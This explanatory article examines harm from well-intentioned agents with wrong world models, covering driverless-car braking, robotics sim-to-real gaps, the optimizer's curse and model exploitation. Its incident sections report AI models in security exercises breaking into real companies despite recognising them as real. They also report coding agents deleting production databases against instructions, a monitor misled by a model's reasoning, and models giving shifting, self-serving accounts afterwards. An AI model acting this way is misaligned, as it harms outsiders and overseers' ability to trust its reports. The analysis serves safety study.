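# Harm from well-intentioned agents whose internal world models are wrong

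## What is well-intentioned harm from a wrong world model?

Many artificial agents choose what to do by predicting the results of each option. A chess program, for example, looks ahead through possible moves. An agent's *world model* is whatever it uses to make these predictions, such as a physics simulator, a neural network trained on data, or knowledge implicit in a language model. When the predictions are false, the agent may do damage while pursuing a goal that nobody would object to. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a pizza delivery drone with a friendly goal that will drop the pizza into traffic if its map labels a highway as the delivery address.

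*Well-intentioned harm* here means harm that would not have occurred if the agent had kept the same goal but held a true belief instead of a false one. The words "goal" and "belief" need not imply a mind. Levine borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which justifies using such words when they help people describe and predict what a system will do. In many engineered systems, the goal is a scoring rule and the belief is a number in a file.

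### A vehicle that brakes too late

Suppose a driverless vehicle approaches a stationary obstacle at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). Its stopping distance $d$ depends on its speed $v$, the friction $\mu$ between tyres and road, and gravity $g$ (9.81 m/s²):

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

The vehicle's model assumes a friction coefficient of 0.7, roughly that of a dry road, and predicts a stopping distance of 7.3 m. The planning software therefore waits to brake until the obstacle is 10 m away, which would leave a margin of 2.7 m if the prediction were right. But the road is slippery, with a true coefficient of 0.3, so the vehicle needs 17 m to stop and hits the obstacle at 6.4 m/s.

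In the field's standard vocabulary, the control software is the *agent*. The *state* is the set of facts that matter for what happens next, here the speed and the distance to the obstacle. An *action* is something the agent can do, such as pressing the brake. A *transition model* gives the next state, or the probabilities of several next states, for each state and action, and it includes the friction value. A *reward* is a number that scores what happens, such as −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and it formally represents the goal. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation, such as "brake when 10 m remain".

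Applying the transition model step after step produces a *rollout*, an imagined sequence of future states. Here is the vehicle's rollout from the moment it brakes, next to what really happens:

| Time since braking began | Rollout (friction 0.7) | Reality (friction 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4.1 m travelled, 6.6 m/s | 4.6 m travelled, 8.5 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 6.6 m travelled, 3.1 m/s | 8.5 m travelled, 7.1 m/s |
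| 1.5 s | at rest after 7.3 m | collision at 10 m, 0.3 s earlier |

Any difference between the two columns is *model mismatch*.

In mathematical notation these pieces form a Markov decision process, $M = (S, A, T, R, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. It also sets how far ahead the agent effectively looks, its *horizon*, which is about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps: 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$. The value of a policy $\pi$ is its expected discounted reward,

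$$J_M(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The agent plans in a model $\hat{M}$, which uses an estimate $\hat{T}$ in place of the true $T$, and looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest $J_{\hat{M}}(\pi)$. In the world, that policy achieves $J_M(\pi)$. The harm comes from the difference between these two values.

Most real agents also cannot see the full state. They must infer it from their sensor observations and past actions, which makes the problem a *partially observable* Markov decision process. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that two histories can look equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in the one fact that separates a safe action from an unsafe one. In their example, a robot approaches an obstacle that has passed out of view. If the robot's internal state loses the obstacle's location, the model predicts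 a clear path, the planner selects it, and a delay in execution may leave too little time to stop.

### Three uses of a world model

Wang and colleagues separate three ways in which predictions enter decisions, and a wrong friction value does its damage differently in each.

The agent may use its model to plan while acting. PlaNet, for example, learned a compact model from camera images and then searched it for good action sequences. An error in the model can then affect every decision, but a correction takes effect at the next one. Developers may instead use the model to train a policy. Dreamer, a successor to PlaNet, learned its policy from many imagined trajectories, and DayDreamer applied this approach to physical robots. The trained policy can keep the model's biases even if it never uses the model again. A vehicle that learned to brake on simulated dry roads will keep braking too late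 on slippery ones until developers retrain it, even if they have corrected the simulator.

The third use is evaluation, in which people run a candidate policy inside the model to decide whether it is fit for use. The model itself then issues no actions, and the harm occurs through a human decision to deploy the policy. Wang and colleagues stress that such a test is worth little unless the evaluating model is sufficiently independent of the system under test. For example, if the simulated test track also uses a friction of 0.7, braking at 10 m passes every time.

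### Telling a wrong belief from a wrong goal

The definition of well-intentioned harm implies a test, which is whether correcting the agent's belief while keeping its goal would prevent the harm. If the vehicle's model had contained the true friction of 0.3, the same planner with the same reward would have started braking at least 17 m out, or reached the 10 m mark at no more than 7.7 m/s. That would have prevented the harm, so the wrong belief was at fault. The correction has to come while the agent still has a choice. Telling the vehicle that the road is slippery when it is 10 m away and moving at 10 m/s would be too late.

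The test also works in reverse. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, list several ways a plan can cause damage its designer did not want. In one, the model is accurate, but the person who set the goal never thought of the vase in the robot's path. Adding "don't break the vase" to the goal solves that. In another, the model wrongly treats the damage as impossible. Adding a requirement to avoid the damage may then achieve nothing, because the planner goes on producing plans that cause damage the model doesn't predict.

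In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) studied twelve people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and played as though they underestimated gravity. The researchers searched for game physics under which the players' actions would have made sense as attempts to land, and found a version that ran more slowly than the real game. They then built an assistant that took each key press, worked out where the player expected it to lead under the slower physics, and chose the action that would lead there under the real physics. With the assistant, crashes fell and successful landings rose, both significantly. Agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

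The test centered on an assistant that kept the players' intent fixed and substituted the game's true dynamics. The assistant did not teach the players anything, and it also changed how the game felt. The craft moved 30% more slowly on average, and players switched actions more than four times as often. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from easier handling rather than a corrected belief.

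Graders of language-model agents already apply a version of this distinction. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) includes a scenario in which an AI can enter an override code that blocks a person's rescue. Under its instructions, an automated judge counts entering the code as harmful only if the AI understood that it would block the rescue. The act does not count if the AI thought the code would send help and entered it to try to save the person. The judge works from a transcript, so it can apply this rule only as far as the transcript reveals what the AI thought the code would do.

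The test can fail altogether when behaviour is the only evidence. A vehicle that strikes the obstacle may have had the goal of stopping and a model with the wrong value of 0.7, or the goal of a gentle collision and the correct value of 0.3. It could have braked at the same mark in either case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a case usually classified as a wrong goal. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The report interprets this as the agent having learned the wrong goal, but an agent that sought the coin and assumed that coins never move would have taken the same route.

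Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an agent's behaviour alone does not determine its reward function. They treat behaviour as the output of a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy and absorbs all of the agent's biases and false beliefs. They prove that any policy is compatible with any reward function, because a planner could ignore the reward and always output that policy. Preferring the simplest explanation does not resolve the ambiguity, because reversing both the reward and the planner yields the same behaviour at about the same complexity. An agent that competently seeks an outcome therefore looks just like one that seeks the opposite and consistently acts against its own goal. This second result is less formal than the first, since it depends on what counts as a reasonable language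 for measuring complexity. They conclude that an observer must add assumptions that observation cannot supply.

Such assumptions are often available. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes research on professional tennis servers, who can safely be assumed to want to win the game. With that assumption and some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, researchers could recover what the players believed about the effect of serving in each direction. Reddy and colleagues likewise needed tasks with known goals, and preferably several tasks, because a player's actions in a single task fit the absurd belief that every key press leads straight to the target. Conversely, researchers can infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, up to a constant, if they observe the agent in two environments that work differently enough. But this inference assumes that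 the agent's beliefs are true. If they are false, the estimated goal is wrong even when it fits the behaviour perfectly.

A false belief that persists despite evidence can look like bad character. In the theoretical model from *Epistemic Traps* (2026), an agent deceives whenever it thinks the risk of being caught is low enough. If its world model cannot represent a high risk, it will keep deceiving no matter how much evidence it sees.

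### Mistakes and misalignment in Google DeepMind's scheme

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), applies this distinction to safety policy. It sorts risks from AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. *Misalignment* means that the AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, while in a *mistake* the system doesn't know that its outputs will lead to the harm. In the paper's example, an agent running a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes an outage.

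The distinction between misalignment and a mistake depends on what the AI "knows", which the paper defines broadly. A harmful output counts as misalignment if the reasons for it are *intrinsic*, meaning factors present in the AI system or its training process, even if the system could not put them into words. It counts as a mistake if the reasons are *extrinsic*. For example, an AI makes a mistake if it tells a user a joke about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral.

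DeepMind's distinction between mistakes and misalignment does not quite match the belief-or-goal test. Shah and colleagues list flawed beliefs among the intrinsic reasons, and one of their misalignment scenarios is a trading system whose training selected it to "honestly believe" that its fraud was legitimate. If the vehicle's model has the value 0.7 because nobody told it about the slippery road, both schemes count the error as a mistake. If it has that value because training rewarded optimism about friction, the belief-or-goal test still classifies the error as a false belief behind an acceptable goal, while DeepMind's definition points to misalignment. Well-intentioned harm is therefore a wider category than DeepMind's mistakes, at least for false beliefs.

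Shah and colleagues then set mistakes aside. Their argument is that a mistake involves no adversary: nothing in the system is trying to get around the safeguards. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should therefore work about as well for AI mistakes as for human ones, and it has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They name four remedies:

- making systems more capable, since mistakes come from a lack of ability or information
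- keeping AI out of settings with extreme stakes
- "shields" that check each action before it takes effect
- deployment in stages, with the stakes rising as engineers find and fix problems.

They still think a mistake could be catastrophic in two settings. An AI scientist might invent something dangerous without realising it, and military competition might push systems into use despite the risks.

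The argument covers only severe harm, meaning enough to significantly harm humanity, so a burnt-out power line or a vehicle in a wall is far too minor to count. Shah and colleagues themselves expect the potential harm from mistakes to grow as AI systems act more in the world. Safeguards against human mistakes also may not work for AI ones. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, observe that society built its protections around the errors people make. Casinos rotate dealers because people slip after doing one task for too long, and hospital staff write on the correct limb before surgery. Schneier and Sanders want research either on language models that err in more human ways or on new systems for catching the errors they do make. Optimisation may also act partly like an adversary. As Wang and colleagues note, it can favour the very actions whose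 results the model predicts too optimistically, and human slips have no such tendency.

### Robotics and the reality gap

Whether ordinary engineering can handle wrong world models is partly an empirical question, and robotics has the longest record of trying. Robots are slow, expensive and breakable, so engineers often develop a controller in simulation and then run it on the physical machine. They call this *sim-to-real transfer*. It has produced drones that beat human champions at racing, along with many failures. It is especially useful for studying wrong beliefs because the world model is explicit. Researchers can look up the friction value in a physics simulator, compare it with a measurement, and run the same controller in simulation and on the real robot.

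Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two quantities that people often confuse. The *reality gap* is the difference between the simulated and the real environment. It has two main parts, one for dynamics and one for perception:

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{real}}\left[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\right]$$

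$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{real}}\left[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

$D$ is any measure of how far apart two predictions are, and $O$ is the sensor model, which gives the observation for each state. The formula averages, over situations that arise in reality, the difference between what comes next in the simulator and in the world (or what the sensors will show in each).

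The *performance gap* belongs to a particular policy. It is the difference between how well that policy does in simulation and in reality:

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|$$

The braking vehicle shows why both are necessary. If a collision scores −1 and we ignore discounting, braking at 10 m earns 0 in simulation and −1 in reality, a performance gap of 1. If the true friction were 0.6, the simulator would still be wrong, but the vehicle would stop in 8.5 m and the performance gap would be zero. With this policy, the vehicle hits the obstacle only when friction is below 0.51. This is why Aljalbout and colleagues consider a perfect simulator neither achievable nor necessary. A small performance gap doesn't prove that a policy is safe, since a policy that hits the obstacle in both simulation and reality also has a gap of zero.

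They trace the reality gap to four sources. The table lists one example of each from their survey and adds what it could do to the vehicle. In every row except the first, the road is dry and the model's value for its friction is exactly right.

| Source of mismatch | Simulation and reality | Possible effect on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Friction is hard to measure and changes over time | At 0.3 instead of 0.7, stopping takes 17 m |
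| Perception | Simulated depth sensors often omit interference from ambient light | A reading 3 m too long means braking with 7 m left, when stopping takes 7.3 m |
| Actuation | Simulated motors respond at once; real ones lag | Brakes that respond 0.3 s late add 3 m, for a total of 10.3 m |
| System design | Simulated messages always arrive; real links delay or lose them | A brake command that arrives on a second attempt, 0.5 s later, adds 5 m |

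Aljalbout and colleagues warn in particular that a mismatch in actuation can dominate a robot's behaviour even when the models of dynamics and perception are perfect.

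## What has this kind of harm looked like in practice?

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi also hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) reports that it dragged her 20 feet (6 metres) and stopped with a rear wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

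### A robotaxi that misread a collision

After a collision, the taxi had to reach a safe state, either by stopping where it was or by pulling over out of traffic. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed its choice second by second. Carrier Management (2024) reported that Exponent found the car had failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reported that she had dropped out of view of the lidar, the laser sensor that detects objects, and that the car mistook the frontal impact for a side collision. Pulling over would have been sensible after a side collision with nobody in the way, but the woman was under the car.

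The evidence for a false belief is unusually good here because the control software classified the impact as a "side impact", which Cruise itself confirmed. Investigators therefore did not have to infer the belief from the car's behaviour. Exponent also linked the errors directly to the car's decision to drive on instead of making an emergency stop, so a true belief would probably have prevented the dragging. It might not have prevented the first impact, because Exponent found that the taxi could not have predicted that another car would throw someone into its lane.

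The harm also depended on the choice of manoeuvre. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars, and Krisher (2023) reported that the updated software keeps them stationary in similar cases. Staying stationary prevents a car from dragging someone even if it misjudges the impact.

The companies under investigation paid for much of this evidence. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm that reviewed Cruise's response had both Cruise and GM as clients, and that the firm's report leaves out GM's internal discussions. That gap matters more for judging the executives than the sensors. But the companies' control over information did affect what outsiders knew at first. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise initially told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman.

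### Security exercises that reached real companies

The firm Irregular builds tests of hacking ability for AI developers. In its capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In several exercises run in 2026, the models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations' systems.

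OpenAI (2026) describes one test in which the fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain. The model broke into the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the simulation, and operated the site using credentials it found. Irregular found no impact beyond the site's own data. OpenAI does not say how many runs were affected or report any sign that the model noticed its mistake.

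Anthropic's accounts are much more detailed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reported three incidents across six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic had reviewed. A later Anthropic assessment, updated on 10 September, added a fourth incident and brought the total to seven runs.

| Claude model | Runs | How its reasoning described the systems it reached | Damage |
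|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Copied user records; in one run, also deleted a user account |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | A simulated internet | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | 1 | A sealed replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company | Broke into one outside system, then stopped |
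| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Machines set up for the exercise | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's personal information |

In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had acted under a "false belief" and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. But according to the same report, Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing its software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which was the correct year.

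By September, Anthropic had withdrawn its claims about what the models believed, saying it had relied too heavily on the models' own accounts. It now attributed the incidents to two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

The researchers reached this view by using something close to the belief-or-goal test. They rewound each transcript to a chosen point, changed the evidence shown to the model, and let it continue many times. The three models they studied in depth responded differently.

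Opus 4.7 already believed that its target was real, so further evidence that it was real made little difference. It acted against the target in about 69% of unmodified continuations and 67% of those in which it saw a record showing that the business was several years old. The rate fell to about 23% when the system displayed a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when a note from the operator prohibited access. Its behavior seems to have depended on the belief that it had permission. The operator's note is weaker evidence for this than the notice, because a model might obey a new order without changing any belief. Opus 4.7 was also careless, since it raised the question of ownership or permission in its reasoning in only 1.5% of re-runs.

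The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and reached the wrong answer. It stopped every time researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, and never stopped when they inserted one saying that the internet was simulated. This supports the false-belief explanation, but the model's original decision to stop may have been lucky, since it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations from the same point without any insertion. Its reading of the evidence was also skewed. Separate copies of the model, shown the same observations one at a time, judged 66% of them to be signs of a real system, compared with 31% in the original reasoning.

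For Mythos 5, the contrast was 79% to about 1%. At one point in its transcript, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of continuations in which the model said it was real or might be from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by its original route, and in 22% of those continuations it looked for a simulated route instead.

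How to judge Mythos 5 therefore depends on how much the test allows its beliefs to be corrected. The model mostly avoided the harm when it was certain the systems were real, but not when it only strongly suspected they were. An agent that cared enough about not hurting outsiders would have stopped once it suspected this, so a false belief can be only part of the explanation. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which may have taught its models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. If training did cause this bias, the behavior would be misalignment rather than a mistake under the definition that Shah and colleagues use.

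The software meant to catch the error could also have made the same mistake. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

Models can also exceed the limits of an exercise without holding false beliefs. In separate tests, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted scope, two of them involving an OpenAI model. OpenAI says that the institute had not explicitly told the models which uses of the open internet were allowed, and that the institute considers this a possible contributing cause.

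### Coding agents that destroyed data

A coding agent's command may have a very different effect from the one the agent expects. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini CLI to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder. According to Gupta's *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as though the folder existed. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that does not exist can give the file the folder's intended name, and the next file moved then replaces it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* records that the agent overwrote all but one of the files.

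The best evidence that the agent believed the folder existed is its sequence of commands, which makes sense only if the folder was there. Gupta had asked for the move, so the agent stayed within its instructions, and nothing suggests that it would have gone ahead if it had known the folder was missing. The agent was also careless. Listing the folder's contents would have exposed the error, and because the agent didn't check, its false belief lasted long enough to do damage.

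The deletion at PocketOS, whose software runs car rental businesses, is harder to interpret. Its founder, Crane, gave a first-hand account in April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found that some credentials did not match and deleted a storage volume to fix this, using an access token from an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the production database, which customers were using, along with its backups.

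On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Railway, which hosted the data, later recovered all of it. Tom's Hardware reproduces Crane's 27 April message announcing the recovery.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had "guessed" that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. If so, it had a false belief about what its command would do. But that belief was only one of several conditions for the harm:

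- The agent's instructions prohibited destructive actions that the user had not requested, and nobody had asked it to delete anything.
- The token gave access to everything in the account, although the task needed almost none of it.
- Railway's interface carried out the deletion immediately, while the company's own dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action.

The last two points come from the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which also suggests that agents often have a wrong model of the difference between production and staging. That is plausible, but Railway has an interest in this explanation, just as Crane has an interest in blaming Railway and Cursor. Nobody has published a re-run in which the agent learned beforehand that the volume was in production. Even if the agent had known this, it might just have deleted something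 else without being asked.

Crane's false belief is easier to establish than the agent's. The token had been created to manage web addresses, and Crane writes that PocketOS would never have stored it if anyone there had known it could delete production data. If they had known in time, the agent would not have found the token in that file.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) describes in detail an incident from July 2026. A developer reworking a personal website gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the site's production database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent used a tool called Prisma to compare two versions of the structure, which required a "shadow database", a disposable database that Prisma empties at the start. The agent gave Prisma the address of the production database, so Prisma wiped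 all 22 tables, including user accounts, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

According to Antipov's headline, the agent confused the production database with a test one, but the command alone cannot establish that. The agent may have thought the address belonged to a disposable database, or it may have known the database was in production but not that Prisma would empty it. A label on the database would correct the first false belief, while correcting the second would require knowledge of Prisma. The agent may also have put the address in the wrong place without any definite belief about which database it was or what Prisma would do.

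Madden (2026) argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that such cases are failures of tools rather than agents. Prisma emptied the shadow database without asking for confirmation, and only its documentation warned against using the same address twice. Madden describes another case in which a project's settings pointed at production and a request to change one field ended with the loss of 87 tables. He writes for the company that makes Prisma, and the article promotes a version without a shadow database. Still, the false-belief explanation can hide the fact that the same mistaken agent would have done much less damage with separate credentials or a confirmation step.

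### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

Some of these accounts rely on what the agent said afterwards. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to treat the details with caution for this reason. When someone asks a language model why it acted, the model generates new text from the conversation so far, including the question and any sign that the user is upset, rather than looking up a stored record of its reasons. The answer may be accurate, but an apology that fits the outcome would look much the same whether or not the model had held the belief it describes.

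Gemini appears to have misdescribed the damage in its apology. A forum thread, *Another AI fail*, quotes the agent as saying it had sent the files to "an unknown location", but according to the AI Incident Database, it had overwritten nearly all of them. If an agent is wrong about what happened to the files, its account of what it believed earlier is no more trustworthy.

When Anthropic's researchers paused the transcripts and asked the models what they were doing, the answers depended heavily on how they asked. In 75% of its answers, Opus 4.7 said it had authorisation. When the researchers then asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover this. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private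 note. When they asked why it was continuing despite an admitted risk, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and claimed to be certain that the environment was simulated.

Reasoning written before an action is better evidence than an apology, because the outcome cannot have shaped it. It can still be incomplete or self-serving, as with Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers say they trust written reasoning and follow-up answers more than their other methods because they have more experience interpreting them. When a model continues an edited transcript, it starts from a record full of its earlier actions, which may push it to continue the same behavior. But edited transcripts are more direct evidence of whether a true belief would have changed the action, since they measure what the model does rather than what it says about itself.

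### What incident counts can show

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of media reports and other accounts, grouped by incident. It is useful for showing that a type of failure has occurred and for finding the original sources, but the number of reports is a poor guide to how much independent evidence there is. *Incident 1676*, the database's entry on the Prisma case, lists three reports, one of which is the developer's own Reddit post. Another dates the event to early August, although Antipov had already written about it on 30 July.

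A larger collection, the security company Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells products for controlling AI agents, so it has a commercial reason to look for such cases and to call them alarming. A more basic problem is that the collection groups cases by the absence of an attacker rather than by cause. It can include false beliefs, ignored instructions and excessive permissions, often all at once, as at PocketOS, so the figure is not a count of well-intentioned harm. It also doesn't give a rate, which would require knowing how many tasks agents carried out without causing damage.

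A rate can be calculated from Anthropic's searches, but it depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The company later searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Seven runs out of 481 million is about one in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower, mainly because most of the added transcripts gave the model little opportunity to do this kind of harm. It would be more useful to know how often models did damage after reaching real systems they had reason to think were simulated, but Anthropic does not report how many runs reached such systems.

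The first search had also missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, including the one that contained the fourth incident. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected by the first three incidents. Neither had detected the activity before the company told them.

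## Why does planning make the errors of a world model worse?

A world model can contain many errors without causing harm, as long as no decision depends on them. Planning makes harm more likely in two ways. A planner compares many options and picks the one with the best predicted result, which favours options that the model overrates. It also feeds the model's predictions back into the model, so an early error can make every later prediction wrong.

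### Picking the best prediction

Suppose the driverless vehicle can choose among 100 manoeuvres, each of which would actually stop it 1 m short of the obstacle. Its model predicts this margin for each manoeuvre with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1 m. The planner picks the manoeuvre with the largest predicted margin, and the largest of 100 such predictions averages 3.5 m. The actual margin is still 1 m, so the planner overestimates it by an average of 2.5 m.

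James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reproduces their main examples. If the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected overestimate depends only on the number of options and the size of the errors:

| Number of equally good options | Expected overestimate of the one picked, in standard deviations |
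|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Planners often consider a very large number of options. TD-MPC2, a leading method for controlling simulated robots, scores 512 candidate action sequences in each of six rounds at every time step. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) cites evidence that TD-MPC2 overestimates the value of its plans. The paper attributes part of the overestimation to planning itself, which applies the model to combinations of states and actions absent from its training data.

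The curse does not depend on normally distributed errors. Ben-Haim gives a short proof for any unbiased predictions. Let $c$ be the option with the highest prediction and $b$ the option that is really best, and write $v$ for true values and $\hat{v}$ for predicted ones. Then

$$\hat{v}_c - v_c \;\geq\; \hat{v}_b - v_b$$

because $c$ has at least as high a prediction as $b$ and at most as high a true value. The right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side averages zero or more.

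The overestimate shrinks when the options' true values differ more. In their 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler recalculated the case of three options whose true values are equally spaced. The expected overestimate falls from 0.85 to 0.54 when the spacing is one standard deviation of the error, and to 0.21 when it is two. The original paper had given 0.22 and 0.05, so the overestimate shrinks much more slowly than they first reported.

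The bias from selection also shrinks when the errors are correlated. If a model overrates every manoeuvre by the same amount, picking the highest prediction adds no further bias. In the original braking example, a single wrong friction value caused the collision, rather than selection among noisy predictions.

An overestimate leads to a bad choice when it puts a worse option ahead of a better one. This is likely when the model is less reliable about some options than others. If 100 manoeuvres are equally good, the planner loses nothing by picking any of them, though it may be overconfident about the margin.

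Suppose a familiar plan is worth 1 and the model predicts its value exactly. The planner also considers some unfamiliar plans that are all worth 0, and the model predicts their values with independent errors of standard deviation 1. With one unfamiliar plan, the planner makes the wrong choice 16% of the time. With 10, it does so 82% of the time, and with 100 it almost never picks the good plan. The model is equally accurate in each case, but a planner that considers more plans is more likely to find one that the model overestimates by more than 1, which makes it look better than the familiar plan.

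Smith and Winkler's remedy was to treat each prediction as a noisy measurement and move it towards the value expected beforehand. For example, if the true values of plans vary as much as the prediction errors do, the planner should believe only half of a plan's predicted advantage over the average plan. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions a similar paper that the blogger co-wrote, which was published a year after Smith and Winkler's and also used this kind of Bayesian correction.

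The correction removes the curse if the planner knows how large its errors are and how much the true values vary. Ben-Haim asks where the planner would get the probabilities this requires. This is a serious problem for a learned world model, which has the least data about the unfamiliar plans whose predictions need the most correction. One response is to plan pessimistically about whatever the model does not know.

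### An agent trained inside a learned game

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave an early demonstration with neural networks in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*. They trained an agent entirely inside a network's imitation of a video game, then put it in the real game. The game is a version of *Doom* in which monsters throw fireballs from the far side of a room. The agent earns a point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100, or about 60 seconds according to *World Models* (2018), the first version of the paper.

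The researchers recorded an agent playing at random. They trained one network to compress each image and another to predict the next compressed image and whether the player would die. These predictions formed an imagined game, and the researchers then used an evolutionary search to find a small controller that survived in it as long as possible.

A setting called the *temperature* controlled how random the imagined game was. The researchers trained agents at five temperatures and tested each in the real game:

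| Temperature | Average score in the imagined game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agents scored almost the maximum in the imagined game but did no better than random play in the real one, where random play averaged 210. Ha and Schmidhuber had seen why in their early experiments, when an agent learned to move in a way that kept the imagined monsters from firing during some rollouts. If a fireball began to form, the agent could also move in a way that extinguished it, but neither trick works in the real game.

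The goal in both games was to survive, so the failure came from false predictions, which the agent found by searching for a high score. The agent had an unusual advantage because its controller could read the internal memory of the network that ran the imagined game. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to a player who can see the internal state of the game's software.

Raising the temperature helped because the tricks no longer worked reliably in a noisier game. At 1.30, however, the noise made the game so hard that the agent learned less. The imagined scores fell steadily as the temperature rose, so only tests in the real game could show that 1.15 was the best of the five settings.

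The experiment used one simple game and networks that were tiny by today's standards. Other agents, such as Dreamer, have since learned useful behaviour from imagined trajectories. But the experiment helped establish the term *model exploitation*, which means preferring a policy that scores higher in the world model but performs worse in reality.

### Why lower prediction error may not help

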